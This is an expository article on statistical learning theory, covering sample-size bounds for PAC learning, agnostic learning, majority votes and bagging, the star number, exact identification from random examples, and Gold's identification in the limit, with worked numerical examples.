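*Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) restates an older version with smaller constants, in which every perfect fit has an error of at most 2(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ))/n. The table shows how many labels this bound requires for an error of 1 per cent, with δ at 5 per cent.

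| Class | VC dimension | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 3,900 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 6,700 |
| Straight-line boundaries in a plane | 3 | 9,500 |
| Upright rectangles in a plane | 4 | 12,300 |
| Linear boundaries with 20 numerical inputs | 21 | 59,500 |

For thresholds, this is more than ten times the 369 labels from the direct argument. A bound that uses only the VC dimension has to hold for every class with that dimension, including classes with much less structure than thresholds.

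### Why fewer labels would not be enough

In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. It applies to every learner, including one whose final rule lies outside H. The proof in the University of Oxford notes uses d inputs that the class shatters. One has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples usually misses more than half of these rare inputs. The no-free-lunch argument applies to the rare inputs because the class shatters them, so the learner's error averages about 2ε.

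The ln(1/δ) term comes from the case of two candidates, which here disagree on a single input with probability 4ε.

For the linear boundaries in the last row of the table, the lower bound is 63 labels, nearly a thousand times smaller than the upper bound. Most of that gap comes from the constants in the two proofs, since ln(1/ε) is only 4.6 when ε is 1 per cent. A learner that picks an arbitrary perfect fit does need the extra labels that the logarithm adds, but *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that a majority vote of three such fits does not.

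If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of labels is enough for every distribution. *The Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) credits the equivalence between finite VC dimension and finite sample complexity to work from the 1980s. Convex shapes in a square, for example, have infinite VC dimension. For any set of points on a circle, the polygon through any chosen subset leaves out all the others, so convex shapes shatter sets of every size. They can still be learned if the inputs are spread evenly over the square. The learner draws the smallest convex shape around the examples labelled 1, and its error goes to zero as the sample grows.

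### When no hypothesis fits perfectly

If the labels contain mistakes or the ground truth lies outside H, the version space may be empty. *Agnostic* PAC learning therefore requires an error within ε of L*, the smallest error of any hypothesis in H. The natural method, *empirical risk minimization*, is to choose the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample.

For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did to a pool of imperfect models. Blum and Sharma use it to show that 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/ε² labels are enough. For conjunctions on 20 bits, that is about 513,000 labels, compared with 2,500 when the truth is a conjunction.

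The learner needs more labels because, as with noisy labels, it has to compare numbers of mistakes. If the best rule has an error of L* = 20 per cent, the learner has to distinguish it from a rule with an error of 21 per cent, a gap of ε = 1 percentage point. After n labels, the expected difference is εn mistakes, but chance moves the counts by roughly √(L* · n). The difference exceeds this variation only once n is larger than about L*/ε².

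This suggests that the number of labels needed is of order (d + ln(1/δ)) × (L*/ε² + 1/ε), which changes gradually from one regime to the other. With ε at 1 per cent, the two terms are equal when L* is also 1 per cent. When L* is 20 per cent, the first term is 20 times the second.

Lower bounds from the 1990s implied that no learner could do better than this, but nobody knew until 2026 whether any learner could achieve it. Researchers had known since 1994 that empirical risk minimization is optimal, up to a constant, when L* is large. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) showed that when L* is small, the excess error of empirical risk minimization can be too large by a factor of √ln(1/L*), and that every other learner that must output a member of H is also suboptimal. They also gave a better learner, but its error bound still had extra logarithmic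 factors when L* was close to zero.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) removed those factors. Its learner starts from the problem of predicting one hidden label when all the others are known. Each possible labelling of n inputs is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and an edge joins any two labellings that differ on one input. Hiding a label leaves two possible corners, so a prediction rule puts an arrow on each edge, pointing to the corner it predicts. The rule's mistakes are the arrows that point away from the true labelling. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that the arrows can be arranged so that, at every corner, the number pointing away is at most k plus terms of order √(dk) and d, where k is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes on that labelling. Averaging such predictions then gives a rule for new inputs.

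This settles how the number of labels depends on d, ε, δ and L*, up to a constant factor. But the error bound in the paper includes a factor of 700 million, so it guarantees nothing for datasets with fewer labels than that, and it gives no reason to stop using empirical risk minimization in practice. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) established the optimal 1/ε² rate for classes whose hypotheses may leave some inputs without a label.

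These results allow any kind of label noise. Fewer labels can be enough when every input has one correct label but the rule behind the labels is not in H, like the earlier rule "the first bit, except that 1110 has label 0". Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, found that the number needed depends on K, the largest number of inputs on which two hypotheses in the class differ. If K is finite, the number is of order K^(1/3)/ε instead of 1/ε², ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d and δ. Their learner chooses the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, then replaces its prediction with the known label on every input whose label it has already seen. For two hypotheses that differ on 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, their bound gives about 284,000 labels, while Hoeffding's inequality gives about 6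 million.

If K is infinite, the number of labels needed can again grow as 1/ε². In their lower bounds, Ben-David and colleagues spread a small probability over many inputs and fix each input's label once, by tossing a slightly biased coin. Memorising labels no longer helps because the learner rarely sees the same input twice, and so it can't tell the fixed labels from random noise. Learning can therefore take as many labels when the ground truth is too complicated for the class as when the labels are unreliable.

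### Are the bounds useless for large networks?

Critics often call these bounds *vacuous* for neural networks, meaning that the error they allow is no better than guessing, and the arithmetic supports this criticism. Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the VC dimension of a common type of network with W weights in L layers as no more than order WL log W. According to the same slides, image classifiers with millions of weights do well on CIFAR-10, which has fewer than 100,000 images.

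Treating the network as a finite class doesn't help much. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, W weights can represent at most 2^(16W) functions, so ln|H| is at most about 11W. With 50,000 labelled images, the finite-class bound on the error is at least 100 per cent for any network with more than about 4,500 weights.

But the guarantee is false for a large enough network, so a better proof could not establish it. Such a network can compute the opposite of a good classifier and use its spare units to correct the answer on each training image. It then has zero training loss but is wrong on almost every new image, like the reversed rule in the four-bit example. Real networks have a lot of spare capacity. Ben-David and colleagues cite experiments in which deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels were completely random.

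Any valid bound that covers every perfect fit must therefore be vacuous for such a network, so the VC dimension of the whole network can't explain why trained networks perform well. Their good performance is consistent with the theory because training does not pick a perfect fit arbitrarily.

The size of a model matters less if the learner chooses among only a limited set of versions of it. For example, if a language model's weights are fixed and the learner chooses a prompt of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the hypotheses are the 50,000^20 possible prompts. Then ln|H| is about 216, however many weights the model has. If a prompt gets all of about 21,900 labels right, its error is guaranteed to be at most 1 per cent, provided that the model was not trained on the labelled examples. With 200 labels the bound is still vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low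 Data* (2025) addresses this problem for small datasets by favouring some prompts over others in advance.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the count of weights with a smaller measure of complexity, the number of features in a model's internal activity, which is in the tens of thousands. With 200,000 calibration examples, this gives GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, a guaranteed loss of at most 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. For Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion weights, the figures are 13.60 and 17.97. With only 32,000 examples, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing. Even the successful bounds show only that the models beat random guessing and don't explain how well they predict text.

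## Why an arbitrary perfect fit needs more labels than a vote of three

The classical bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of ln(1/ε). Picking perfect fits arbitrarily can require that many more labels, but a majority vote of three avoids the extra factor. An example with 1,000 inputs shows where the factor comes from.

### The coupon-collector example

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and H contains every function that gives the label 1 to at most ten of them. The VC dimension d is then 10. The ground truth labels every input 0, so the learner receives only 0s.

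A learner that always picks a perfect fit with as many 1s as possible gives the label 1 to ten inputs it has not seen, say the first ten in some fixed order. Its error therefore stays at 1 per cent until fewer than ten inputs remain unseen.

Working out how long this takes is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets it takes to complete a set of coupons if each packet contains a random one. When k inputs are still unseen, the next new one takes 1,000/k draws on average. Summing this from k = 1,000 down to k = 10 gives about 4,660 draws. In general, with N = d/ε inputs, the number of draws is roughly (d/ε) ln(1/ε), which has the same logarithmic factor as the classical bound.

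A learner that picks the perfect fit with the fewest 1s does much better. It gives the label 1 only to inputs it has seen with that label, so it never makes a mistake on the all-0 ground truth. Its worst case is a ground truth with ten 1s, where it mislabels the 1s it hasn't seen. Its average error there falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent after about 690 labels. The learner that picks the perfect fit with the most 1s from the same class needs about 5,300 labels to reach 0.5 per cent on the all-0 ground truth.

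### The star number

The example needs many labels because, for each of the 1,000 inputs, H contains a function that differs from the ground truth on that input alone. Even with labels for 999 different inputs, one such function still fits. The *star number* s of a class, which is 1,000 here, is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for each input in the set, some hypothesis differs from a fixed one on that input and agrees with it on the rest.

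Thresholds on a line have a star number of 2, because only the nearest input on each side of the cut-off can change its label without changing another label. Intervals on a line have an infinite star number, because any number of chosen inputs can lie outside the fixed interval, and a short interval around any one of them differs from the fixed interval on that input only. The star number is at least the VC dimension, since a class that can label d inputs in every possible way can also change any one label alone.

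Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proves that with probability at least 1 − δ every perfect fit has an error of at most a constant times

(d ln(min(s, n)/d) + ln(1/δ))/n,

where the first logarithm counts as 1 if it would be smaller. Once n exceeds the star number, that logarithm stops growing. If the star number is infinite, then for every n there is a distribution on which some perfect fit has an error of order ln(n)/n. A guarantee proportional to 1/n for all perfect fits therefore exists exactly when the star number is finite.

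This bound describes how the error shrinks, but it is a poor guide to actual sample sizes. With the constants from Hanneke's proof, it gives about 35,000 labels for learning a threshold to within 1 per cent, when 369 are enough.

The VC dimension and the star number together still don't determine how many labels an arbitrary perfect fit needs. In a second class on the same 1,000 inputs, the functions label nine particular inputs freely and give the label 1 to at most one of the other 991. This class also has a VC dimension of 10 and a star number of 1,000. But if the ground truth is again all 0s, even the worst perfect fit reaches an average error of 0.5 per cent after about 810 labels instead of 5,300, because it can give the label 1 to only one of the 991 inputs. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016) reach the same conclusion about the two numbers in *Localization of VC Classes* and propose a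 measure of how much the hypotheses close to the best one vary.

An infinite star number also concerns the worst distribution. Linear boundaries have an infinite star number, since a line can separate any single point on a circle from the rest. But when the boundaries pass through the origin and the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution such as the normal, every perfect fit is optimal up to a constant. Balcan and Long proved this, and Hanneke recovers it as a special case. *Learning a Group Element from Its Action* (2026) describes a family of classes in which all perfect fits are optimal in this sense whatever the distribution. In these classes, the ground truth is an element of a mathematical group, and each example shows where that element sends an input.

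### When choosing a better fit is enough

The learner with the fewest 1s is an instance of the *Closure algorithm*, which labels an input 1 only if every perfect fit does. Its output is a perfect fit from H when H is *intersection-closed*, meaning that for any two functions in H, H also contains the function that outputs 1 only where both do. Conjunctions and upright rectangles are both intersection-closed. For rectangles, the algorithm outputs the smallest one that contains every example labelled 1. Hanneke proves that the algorithm's error is at most (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/n, with no extra logarithmic factor.

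The proof relies on the fact that a new example can only shrink the set of inputs the algorithm gets wrong. Suppose that after half of the n labels this set has probability p. About pn/2 of the remaining examples fall inside it, and they amount to a fresh random sample from that region. The final rule fits all of them, so the classical bound applies within the region and limits the final error to order

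p × (d/(pn)) ln(pn/d).

The two factors of p outside the logarithm cancel. If p was of order d/n with n/2 labels, the logarithm is a constant, so the same bound also holds with n labels.

For upright rectangles and an error of 1 per cent, this bound requires about 15,000 labels, more than the 12,300 that the classical bound requires for every perfect fit. It is better than the classical bound only beyond about 124,000 labels.

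For other classes, no choice of perfect fit is good enough. Suppose there are 1,010 inputs and H contains only functions that give the label 1 to exactly ten of them. The ten inputs whose true label is 1 never occur, and the other 1,000 are equally likely. The learner again sees only 0s, so a perfect fit must give the label 1 to ten unseen inputs. If the ten true 1s were picked at random, the data can't distinguish them from other inputs that haven't been drawn yet. After about 4,600 labels, about ten of the 1,000 inputs are still undrawn, so on average about half of the learner's ten guesses are wrong. A learner that may output a function outside H can answer 0 everywhere and make no mistakes on inputs that occur.

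### From thousands of voters to three

A majority vote is a simple way to get a function that need not belong to H. In 2015 Hans Simon proved that voting reduces the factor ln(n/d) in the error bound. His simplest version takes a vote of three perfect fits, one trained on the first third of the data, one on the first two thirds and one on all of it, which reduces the factor to ln ln(n/d). Using more voters reduces it further but increases the constant in the bound.

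*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed the logarithmic factor completely. This matched the lower bound up to a constant and solved a problem that had been open for decades. The algorithm splits the data into quarters and calls itself three times on the first quarter. Each call adds a different two of the other three quarters to every training set it builds, so each group of voters never sees one quarter. The other two groups train on that quarter, so they fit the examples in it that the group gets wrong. With 4^10 labels, about a million, this produces 3^10 = 59,049 training sets. According to *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), each contains at least half of the data.

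Practitioners already had a method that takes much less computation. *Bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each voter on examples drawn at random from the dataset with replacement. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proves that it is also optimal up to a constant factor, and that 18 ln(2n/δ) voters are enough. For a million labels and a δ of 5 per cent, that is 316 voters. Larsen could not simply reuse Hanneke's proof, because a modest number of random training sets together cover nearly all the data and leave almost no examples unseen.

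*Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of voters to three. Its learner splits the data into thirds, trains a perfect fit on each and takes the majority vote. The paper proved that this learner's average error is of the optimal order d/n. It also showed that Simon's nested version, which gives two of the voters more data, can do worse. For some classes, the voters trained on overlapping data make the same mistakes, and the ln ln(n/d) factor remains.

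### Why two fits rarely make the same mistake

The proof for the average error compares how often one fit is wrong with how often two independent fits are wrong together:

1. The vote is wrong on an input only if at least two of the three fits are. Its error is therefore at most the sum of three overlaps, one for each pair of fits, where an overlap is the probability of the inputs that both fits get wrong.
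2. Let p(x) be the probability that a perfect fit trained on a random third is wrong on input x. Fits trained on separate thirds are independent, so two of them are both wrong on x with probability p(x)².
3. Inputs with a high p(x) must be rare. Take the region where p(x) is about a, and let β be its probability. A third with m examples has about βm of them in this region, so the classical bound limits a perfect fit's error there to order (d/(βm)) ln(βm/d). But the average error there is a, so β is at most of order (d/m) × (1/a) ln(1/a).
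4. This region adds a²β to the overlap, which is at most of order (d/m) × a ln(1/a). Adding up the regions where a is near 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a constant times d/m.

For a single fit, the region adds aβ instead, which is at most (d/m) ln(1/a). This bound does not shrink as a gets smaller. Much of a single fit's error can therefore come from inputs that it gets wrong only on a few unlucky training samples, and a second independent fit is unlikely to repeat those mistakes.

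Even when the average error is low, an occasional sample can give a very high error. For a chosen δ, Aden-Ali and colleagues proved a bound with an extra doubly logarithmic factor, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in June 2026. They draw q test inputs instead of one and bound the probability that two fits are both wrong on all of them. They add the test inputs one at a time, repeating step 3 for the samples on which a fit is wrong on all the earlier inputs. With q close to ln(1/δ), this gives the optimal bound. Rawal's original proof was much longer. The two found the shorter one by repeatedly running the language model GPT-5.5 Pro on a prompt containing hints from the original proof.

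The vote may not fit the training labels perfectly. Only one of the three voters has trained on any given example, so if the other two are wrong on it, the vote is wrong. *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) proves that the average training error of such a vote is at most twice the error of a single fit trained on a third of the data. The vote is therefore useful for prediction, but it doesn't identify any member of H as the ground truth.

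### Is the vote worth using?

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove that the vote's error is at most 10^7 × (d + ln(1/δ))/n. For linear boundaries with 20 numerical inputs, d is 21. At a δ of 5 per cent, this bound requires about 24 billion labels to guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent, while the classical bound requires 59,500 for any single perfect fit. The new bound is the smaller of the two only when n has more than 1.7 million digits, so it is no reason to choose the vote for any real dataset.

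The constant reflects the proof technique more than the vote's actual performance. In the coupon-collector example, we can estimate the vote's error directly. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed to reduce the average error to half of d/N, with d = 10. The ground truth is all 0s for the first two learners and has ten 1s for the last, which is that learner's worst case.

| Inputs (N) | Target error | One fit with the most 1s | Vote of three such fits | One fit with the fewest 1s |
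|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 300 | 450 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5,300 | 4,400 | 690 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 990,000 | 440,000 | 69,000 |

In the last two rows the vote's error is about 2.2 × d/n, so the constant is 2.2 instead of ten million. But with 100 inputs the vote does worse than an arbitrary single fit, because each voter gets only a third of the labels and the logarithm that voting removes is small. The vote's advantage grows slowly as the target error falls. A well-chosen single fit does better than both in every row. Finding one requires knowing something about the class, though, while the vote works with any method of finding perfect fits.

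### What happens when the distribution stays fixed

All of these bounds allow the worst distribution to change with n. In the coupon-collector example, the number of inputs has to grow with the number of labels. If it stayed at 1,000, the learner would have seen every input after about 7,500 draws on average, and then even the worst perfect fit would be exactly right. In practice, the source of the data usually stays the same while the dataset grows.

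Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, ask how fast the average error of the worst perfect fit falls in that case. The constants may now depend on the distribution. For any class of at least three hypotheses that perfect fits can learn at all, they find only four possibilities:

- **Exponential**, if H is finite. As with a pool of candidates, the chance that any hypothesis with a non-zero error still fits shrinks exponentially.
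- **1/n**, for some infinite classes, such as thresholds on the whole numbers. If every label is 0, the worst fit puts the cut-off just above the largest number seen. It errs only if the next number is larger than all n before it, which has probability at most 1/(n + 1).
- **ln(n)/n**, for other infinite classes with finite VC dimension. An example is the class of functions that give the label 1 to exactly one whole number. A single distribution can contain coupon-collector problems of ever larger size, so the logarithm never goes away.
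- **Arbitrarily slow**, if the VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the inputs come in blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each hypothesis gives the label 1 to at least half of one block and 0 to everything else. If all labels are 0, a bad fit can be wrong on half of any block until the learner has seen more than half of it. Giving the large blocks enough probability makes the error fall as slowly as one likes.

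Whether the rate is 1/n or ln(n)/n depends on whether the class has an infinite *star-eluder sequence*, an endless list of labelled inputs arranged in groups of 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every group, the same function must have rivals that each differ from it on just one input in the group and fit every earlier label. An infinite star number is not enough for the ln(n)/n rate, because it allows a different function for each size of group. Some classes therefore have a worst-case rate of ln(n)/n over all distributions, but a rate of 1/n on each distribution taken separately.

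The best learner's error can fall much faster than the worst perfect fit's. In the class of functions that label exactly one input 1, a learner can predict 0 everywhere until it sees an example labelled 1, which identifies the ground truth. If the input labelled 1 has probability p, the learner's average error after n labelled examples is p(1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially. Hanneke and Xu give classes in which the best learner's error falls exponentially while the worst perfect fit's error falls arbitrarily slowly.

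### Predicting numbers instead of classes

The same comparison applies to regression, where the labels are numbers. *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou, 2026) studies labels between 0 and 1 and counts a prediction as wrong if it is off by more than a chosen amount γ. In place of the VC dimension, it uses the *γ-graph dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that meets the following condition. The class must contain a hypothesis h such that, for every way of splitting the set in two, some hypothesis in the class matches h exactly on the first part and differs from h by more than γ at every input in the second.

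The median of three perfect fits, each trained on separate data, provably reaches an average error of ε with a number of labels of order (γ-graph dimension)/ε. For some classes, any learner that must output a single hypothesis from H needs an extra factor of ln(1/ε). In the worst case, using more than three fits cannot improve on the median by more than a constant factor. For every class with a γ-graph dimension of at least 2, perfect fits can be chosen whose mistakes overlap so much that combining more of them does not help, provided that the combined prediction always equals one of the individual predictions.

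Unlike in the binary case, combining fits fails completely for some learnable classes. Suppose there are a million inputs. Each hypothesis outputs 0 on 1,000 of them and, on all the rest, a value above γ that no other hypothesis uses. The data come only from the 1,000 inputs on which the ground truth outputs 0. Suppose a learner sees 50 labels and combines ten hypotheses that fit them. Between them, the ten output 0 on at most 10,000 inputs. On every other input all ten exceed γ, and so does their mean, their median or any other value between the smallest and the largest. If the 1,000 inputs were picked at random, the combined prediction is wrong on about 94 per cent of the data. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of labels and hypotheses, the error can be made arbitrarily close to 100 per cent by using enough inputs.

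Yet the class is easy to learn. A single label other than 0 identifies the ground truth, because no other hypothesis uses that value. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees such a label has an average error below 1/n on every distribution.

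## Identifying the ground truth exactly from random examples

The guarantees for votes and single fits all allow a small error, but exact identification requires the learner to output a function that agrees with the ground truth on every possible input. The number of random examples this takes depends mostly on how similar the two most similar hypotheses in the class are, and the VC dimension predicts it poorly.

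### Right under every distribution

Computer scientists also call this goal *exact learning*, a term that goes back to Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. It amounts to being right under every distribution of inputs, because a hypothesis that is wrong on even one input has an error of 100 per cent under a distribution that always produces that input.

György and colleagues extend the definition to questions with several acceptable answers, where the learner must give an acceptable one every time.

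### Why close rivals are expensive

Let Δ now be the smallest disagreement probability between any two hypotheses in H. György and colleagues prove the lower bound of 1/(2Δ) random examples, which the threshold rules illustrated earlier, as follows:

1. Take two hypotheses that disagree with probability Δ. The chance that all n examples fall where they agree is (1 − Δ)^n.
2. When that happens, the dataset is the same whichever of the two is true. The learner gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.
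3. The learner's two failure probabilities, one for each possible truth, therefore add up to at least (1 − Δ)^n. The larger of them is at least half of that.
4. (1 − Δ)^n is at least 1 − nΔ, which is more than 1/2 when n is below 1/(2Δ). The larger failure probability is then at least 1/4.

The proof assumes nothing about how the learner works. It may have unlimited computing power, take votes or toss coins.

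The earlier calculation for a pool of candidates gives an upper bound of (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/Δ labels, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order ln|H|. For example, for all Boolean functions on 20 bits, with the 1,048,576 inputs equally likely, Δ is 1/1,048,576. The lower bound is then 524,288 labels and the upper bound is about 760 billion. But the learner can be sure of the function once it has seen every input, and about 17.7 million draws give it a 95 per cent chance of seeing them all.

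The upper bound is so high because it is calculated as if every rival were as close to the truth as the closest one. The number of labels needed depends much more on how many rivals are very close to the truth than on the size of the class. Most rivals differ from the truth on about half of all inputs, and a few dozen labels eliminate nearly all of them. Only 1,048,576 rivals differ from the truth on a single input, and applying the union bound to those alone gives the right figure of 17.7 million.

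For this class, exact identification does not take much more data than approximation, because seeing all but 1 per cent of the inputs already takes 4.8 million draws. The difference is far greater for simple classes, where relatively few labels make the error small.

### Comparing two numbers

György and colleagues give an example that looks easy. Each input is a string of d bits, drawn uniformly at random and read as two binary numbers of d/2 bits each. One hypothesis labels the string 1 when the left number is at least as large as the right. The other labels it 1 only when the left number is greater.

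Both rules are linear. Multiplying each bit of the left number by its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on) and each bit of the right number by minus its place value, then adding the results, gives the left number minus the right. The first rule checks whether this total is at least 0, and the second checks whether it is above 0. Both labels are about equally common, but the rules differ only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−d/2).

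When d is 40, the two rules disagree on one input in 1,048,576. With fewer than 524,288 examples, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of the two rules, and a 95 per cent chance of picking the right one requires about 2.4 million. A learner that tolerates an error of 1 per cent needs no labels to choose between them, because either is accurate enough. Even if it has to consider every linear rule on 40 bits, 115,000 labels are enough by the classical bound.

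| Bits (d) | The two rules differ on one input in | Labels needed to tell them apart (lower bound) | Labels that are enough for 1% error with any linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 512 | 59,500 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 115,000 |
| 60 | 1.07 billion | 537 million | 170,500 |
| 100 | 1.13 quadrillion | 563 trillion | 281,600 |

The last column grows roughly in proportion to d, while the lower bound doubles with every two extra bits.

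Identifying an arbitrary linear rule exactly is harder still. The rule that labels everything 0 and the rule that gives the label 1 only to the all-0 string are both linear, and they differ on a single string, so for 40 bits the lower bound is about 550 billion labels. György and colleagues use this pair to challenge the common explanation that models fail because their training data did not cover part of the input space. Here the distribution covers every string equally, and the learner still fails.

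The difficulty depends as much on the source of the examples as on the rules. If 1 per cent of the training inputs were pairs of equal numbers, 230 labels would give the same 95 per cent chance. One deliberately chosen pair would settle the question, but only if whoever chooses it knows that ties matter.

### The cost of having no preferences

The lower bound is limited because it shows only that a learner fails on one of two possible truths, and a developer may care about just one of them. A program that always outputs "left is at least right" identifies that rule without any labels.

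György and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, for *symmetric* learners. A learner is symmetric under a transformation if transforming the data before learning has the same effect as transforming the learned function afterwards. With *label symmetry*, for example, flipping every training label flips every prediction. With *variable symmetry*, reordering the bits of every input only reorders them in the learned rule.

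Suppose the transformation leaves the input distribution unchanged, as any reordering of bits does when all strings are equally likely. The learner must then fail on a rule h exactly as often as on the transformed version of h. In the earlier proof, the two failure probabilities added up to at least 1/2, so since they are equal here, each is at least 1/4. If h and its transformed version disagree with probability D, the learner needs at least 1/(2D) examples to get its failure probability on h below 1/4. This bound holds for any such transformation that changes h, and is strongest for the one with the smallest D.

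This applies to ordinary neural networks because training by gradient descent usually starts from random weights. In a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of network, the initial weights have the same distribution for every input position, and the training steps treat all positions alike. For example, if the ground truth is "left is at least right", swapping the last two bits of the left number changes that number by 1 when the bits differ, which happens half the time. The label then changes only if the right number equals the larger of the left number's values before and after the swap. For 40 input bits, D is therefore one in 2,097,152, and the network needs at least 1,048,576 examples.

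Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, do distinguish positions, but before training nothing makes them treat the symbol 0 differently from the symbol 1. Swapping the two symbols changes "at least" in the rule to "at most", and flipping the labels then changes "at most" to "greater than". The resulting rule differs from the original only on ties, so the bound for 40 bits is again 524,288. The argument covers a transformer trained from scratch on random strings, but not one already trained on ordinary text, where 0 and 1 have different roles.

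György and colleagues see the theorem as a precise version of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that general-purpose networks would be bad at learning systematic rules. The theorem applies beyond networks, because any learner without a preference between two similar rules needs data to choose between them. A designer can reduce the amount needed by building in knowledge of the task.

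Simulations suggest that actual training methods have further problems. When a linear rule can fit the data, gradient descent with the standard cross-entropy loss converges to the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. György and colleagues trained this classifier to compare two numbers, using only examples close to the true boundary, where the numbers are equal or differ by one, so ties were common. Even so, the number of examples needed to get every input right grew exponentially with the number of bits. In another simulation, they chose a small dataset for which the maximum-margin classifier would be exactly right, but gradient descent took a very long time to reach it.

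Further training can also make an exact model inexact. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Guy Van den Broeck set a transformer's weights so that it solved a logic problem perfectly. After training to predict the next token on examples of the same problem, the transformer no longer solved it perfectly.

### Identification without a deadline

These bounds all assume that the learner must succeed within a fixed number of labels, whichever hypothesis is true. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learning with no cap on the number of labels. In *identification in the limit*, the learner sees labelled examples one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every input, and guesses after each. It succeeds if, for every possible ground truth, it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again. It does not have to detect when this has happened.

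A simple method is to list the hypotheses and always guess the first that fits all the labels so far. If the ground truth is number 500 on the list, each earlier hypothesis that differs from it is wrong on some input. Those inputs all appear eventually, and from then on the guess never changes. This method works for threshold rules on the whole numbers, but no fixed number of labels is enough for every cut-off, because if all labels so far are 0, the cut-off may still lie beyond the largest number seen.

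Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, illustrates the same idea with the question of whether all ravens are black. Someone who answers yes until a raven of another colour appears will eventually be right and stay right, provided that any such raven would turn up sooner or later. Nobody can say in advance how many ravens are enough. Identification in the limit allows the sufficient number of examples to depend on which hypothesis is true, whereas a deadline requires a single number that works for all of them.

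*Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples* (2026) studies how to identify, from random samples, which attributes in a table are indispensable for determining the label. For any fixed finite population, the natural estimate is eventually correct with probability one. But no sample size works for all populations if the informative cases can be arbitrarily rare.

Gold proved that, even without a deadline, no program can identify every computable function in the limit from inputs and outputs alone. If some program could, we could give it inputs in order, all labeled 0, until its current guess predicts 0 for the next input. This must happen, because the program has to succeed if all remaining labels are 0. We would then label that next input 1 instead, and repeat the process forever. The resulting function is computable, since we can compute each label by running the program,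 but the program guesses wrongly infinitely often.

A learner cannot list all the hypotheses here because no program can list exactly those programs that finish on every input. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that limiting running time solves this problem. For example, a learner can identify every function computable in polynomial time because it can attach a time limit to each program on its list and stop any that exceeds it.

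Having both positive and negative examples also matters. Gold also studied learners that see only positive examples, such as grammatical sentences. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) restates his finding that such learners can identify the truth within any finite collection of languages, but not within some infinite ones. Suppose the collection contains every finite set of strings and also the set of all strings. A teacher can repeat old strings until the learner guesses a finite set, then add new ones until it guesses the set of all strings, and keep alternating so that the learner never settles on an answer. Producing new valid strings is much easier than identifying the language. As *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) recounts, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is possible for every collection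 that can be listed.

Lin ranks three goals from highest to lowest: actually reaching the exact truth, probably reaching it, and probably getting close. Lin argues that inquiry should "strive for the highest achievable", which means aiming for exactness whenever the problem permits it. But the ranking concerns what happens eventually, so it gives no reason to think that exactness is worth half a million extra labels.

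### Do reasoning systems need to be exact?

György and colleagues argue that developers who want AI systems to reason reliably should aim for exact learning instead of high average accuracy. Their argument depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

György and colleagues start from the premise that a reasoning problem has a correct answer whether or not anyone has labelled it. In image recognition the labels define the task, but in arithmetic, or in applying a clear set of insurance rules, the rules determine the answer to every well-formed case. This seems right, although problems in ordinary language are often not fully specified, as they acknowledge.

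They add that nobody knows which questions people will ask a general-purpose system, so no single distribution is the right one to average over. This is a good reason to distrust a single benchmark, but a weaker reason to demand success under every distribution, since some are far more plausible than others. When the task is comparing two numbers, for example, nobody expects a system to face only ties. But the uniform distribution would be a bad guide too, because in real use people compare equal amounts much more often than once in a million times.

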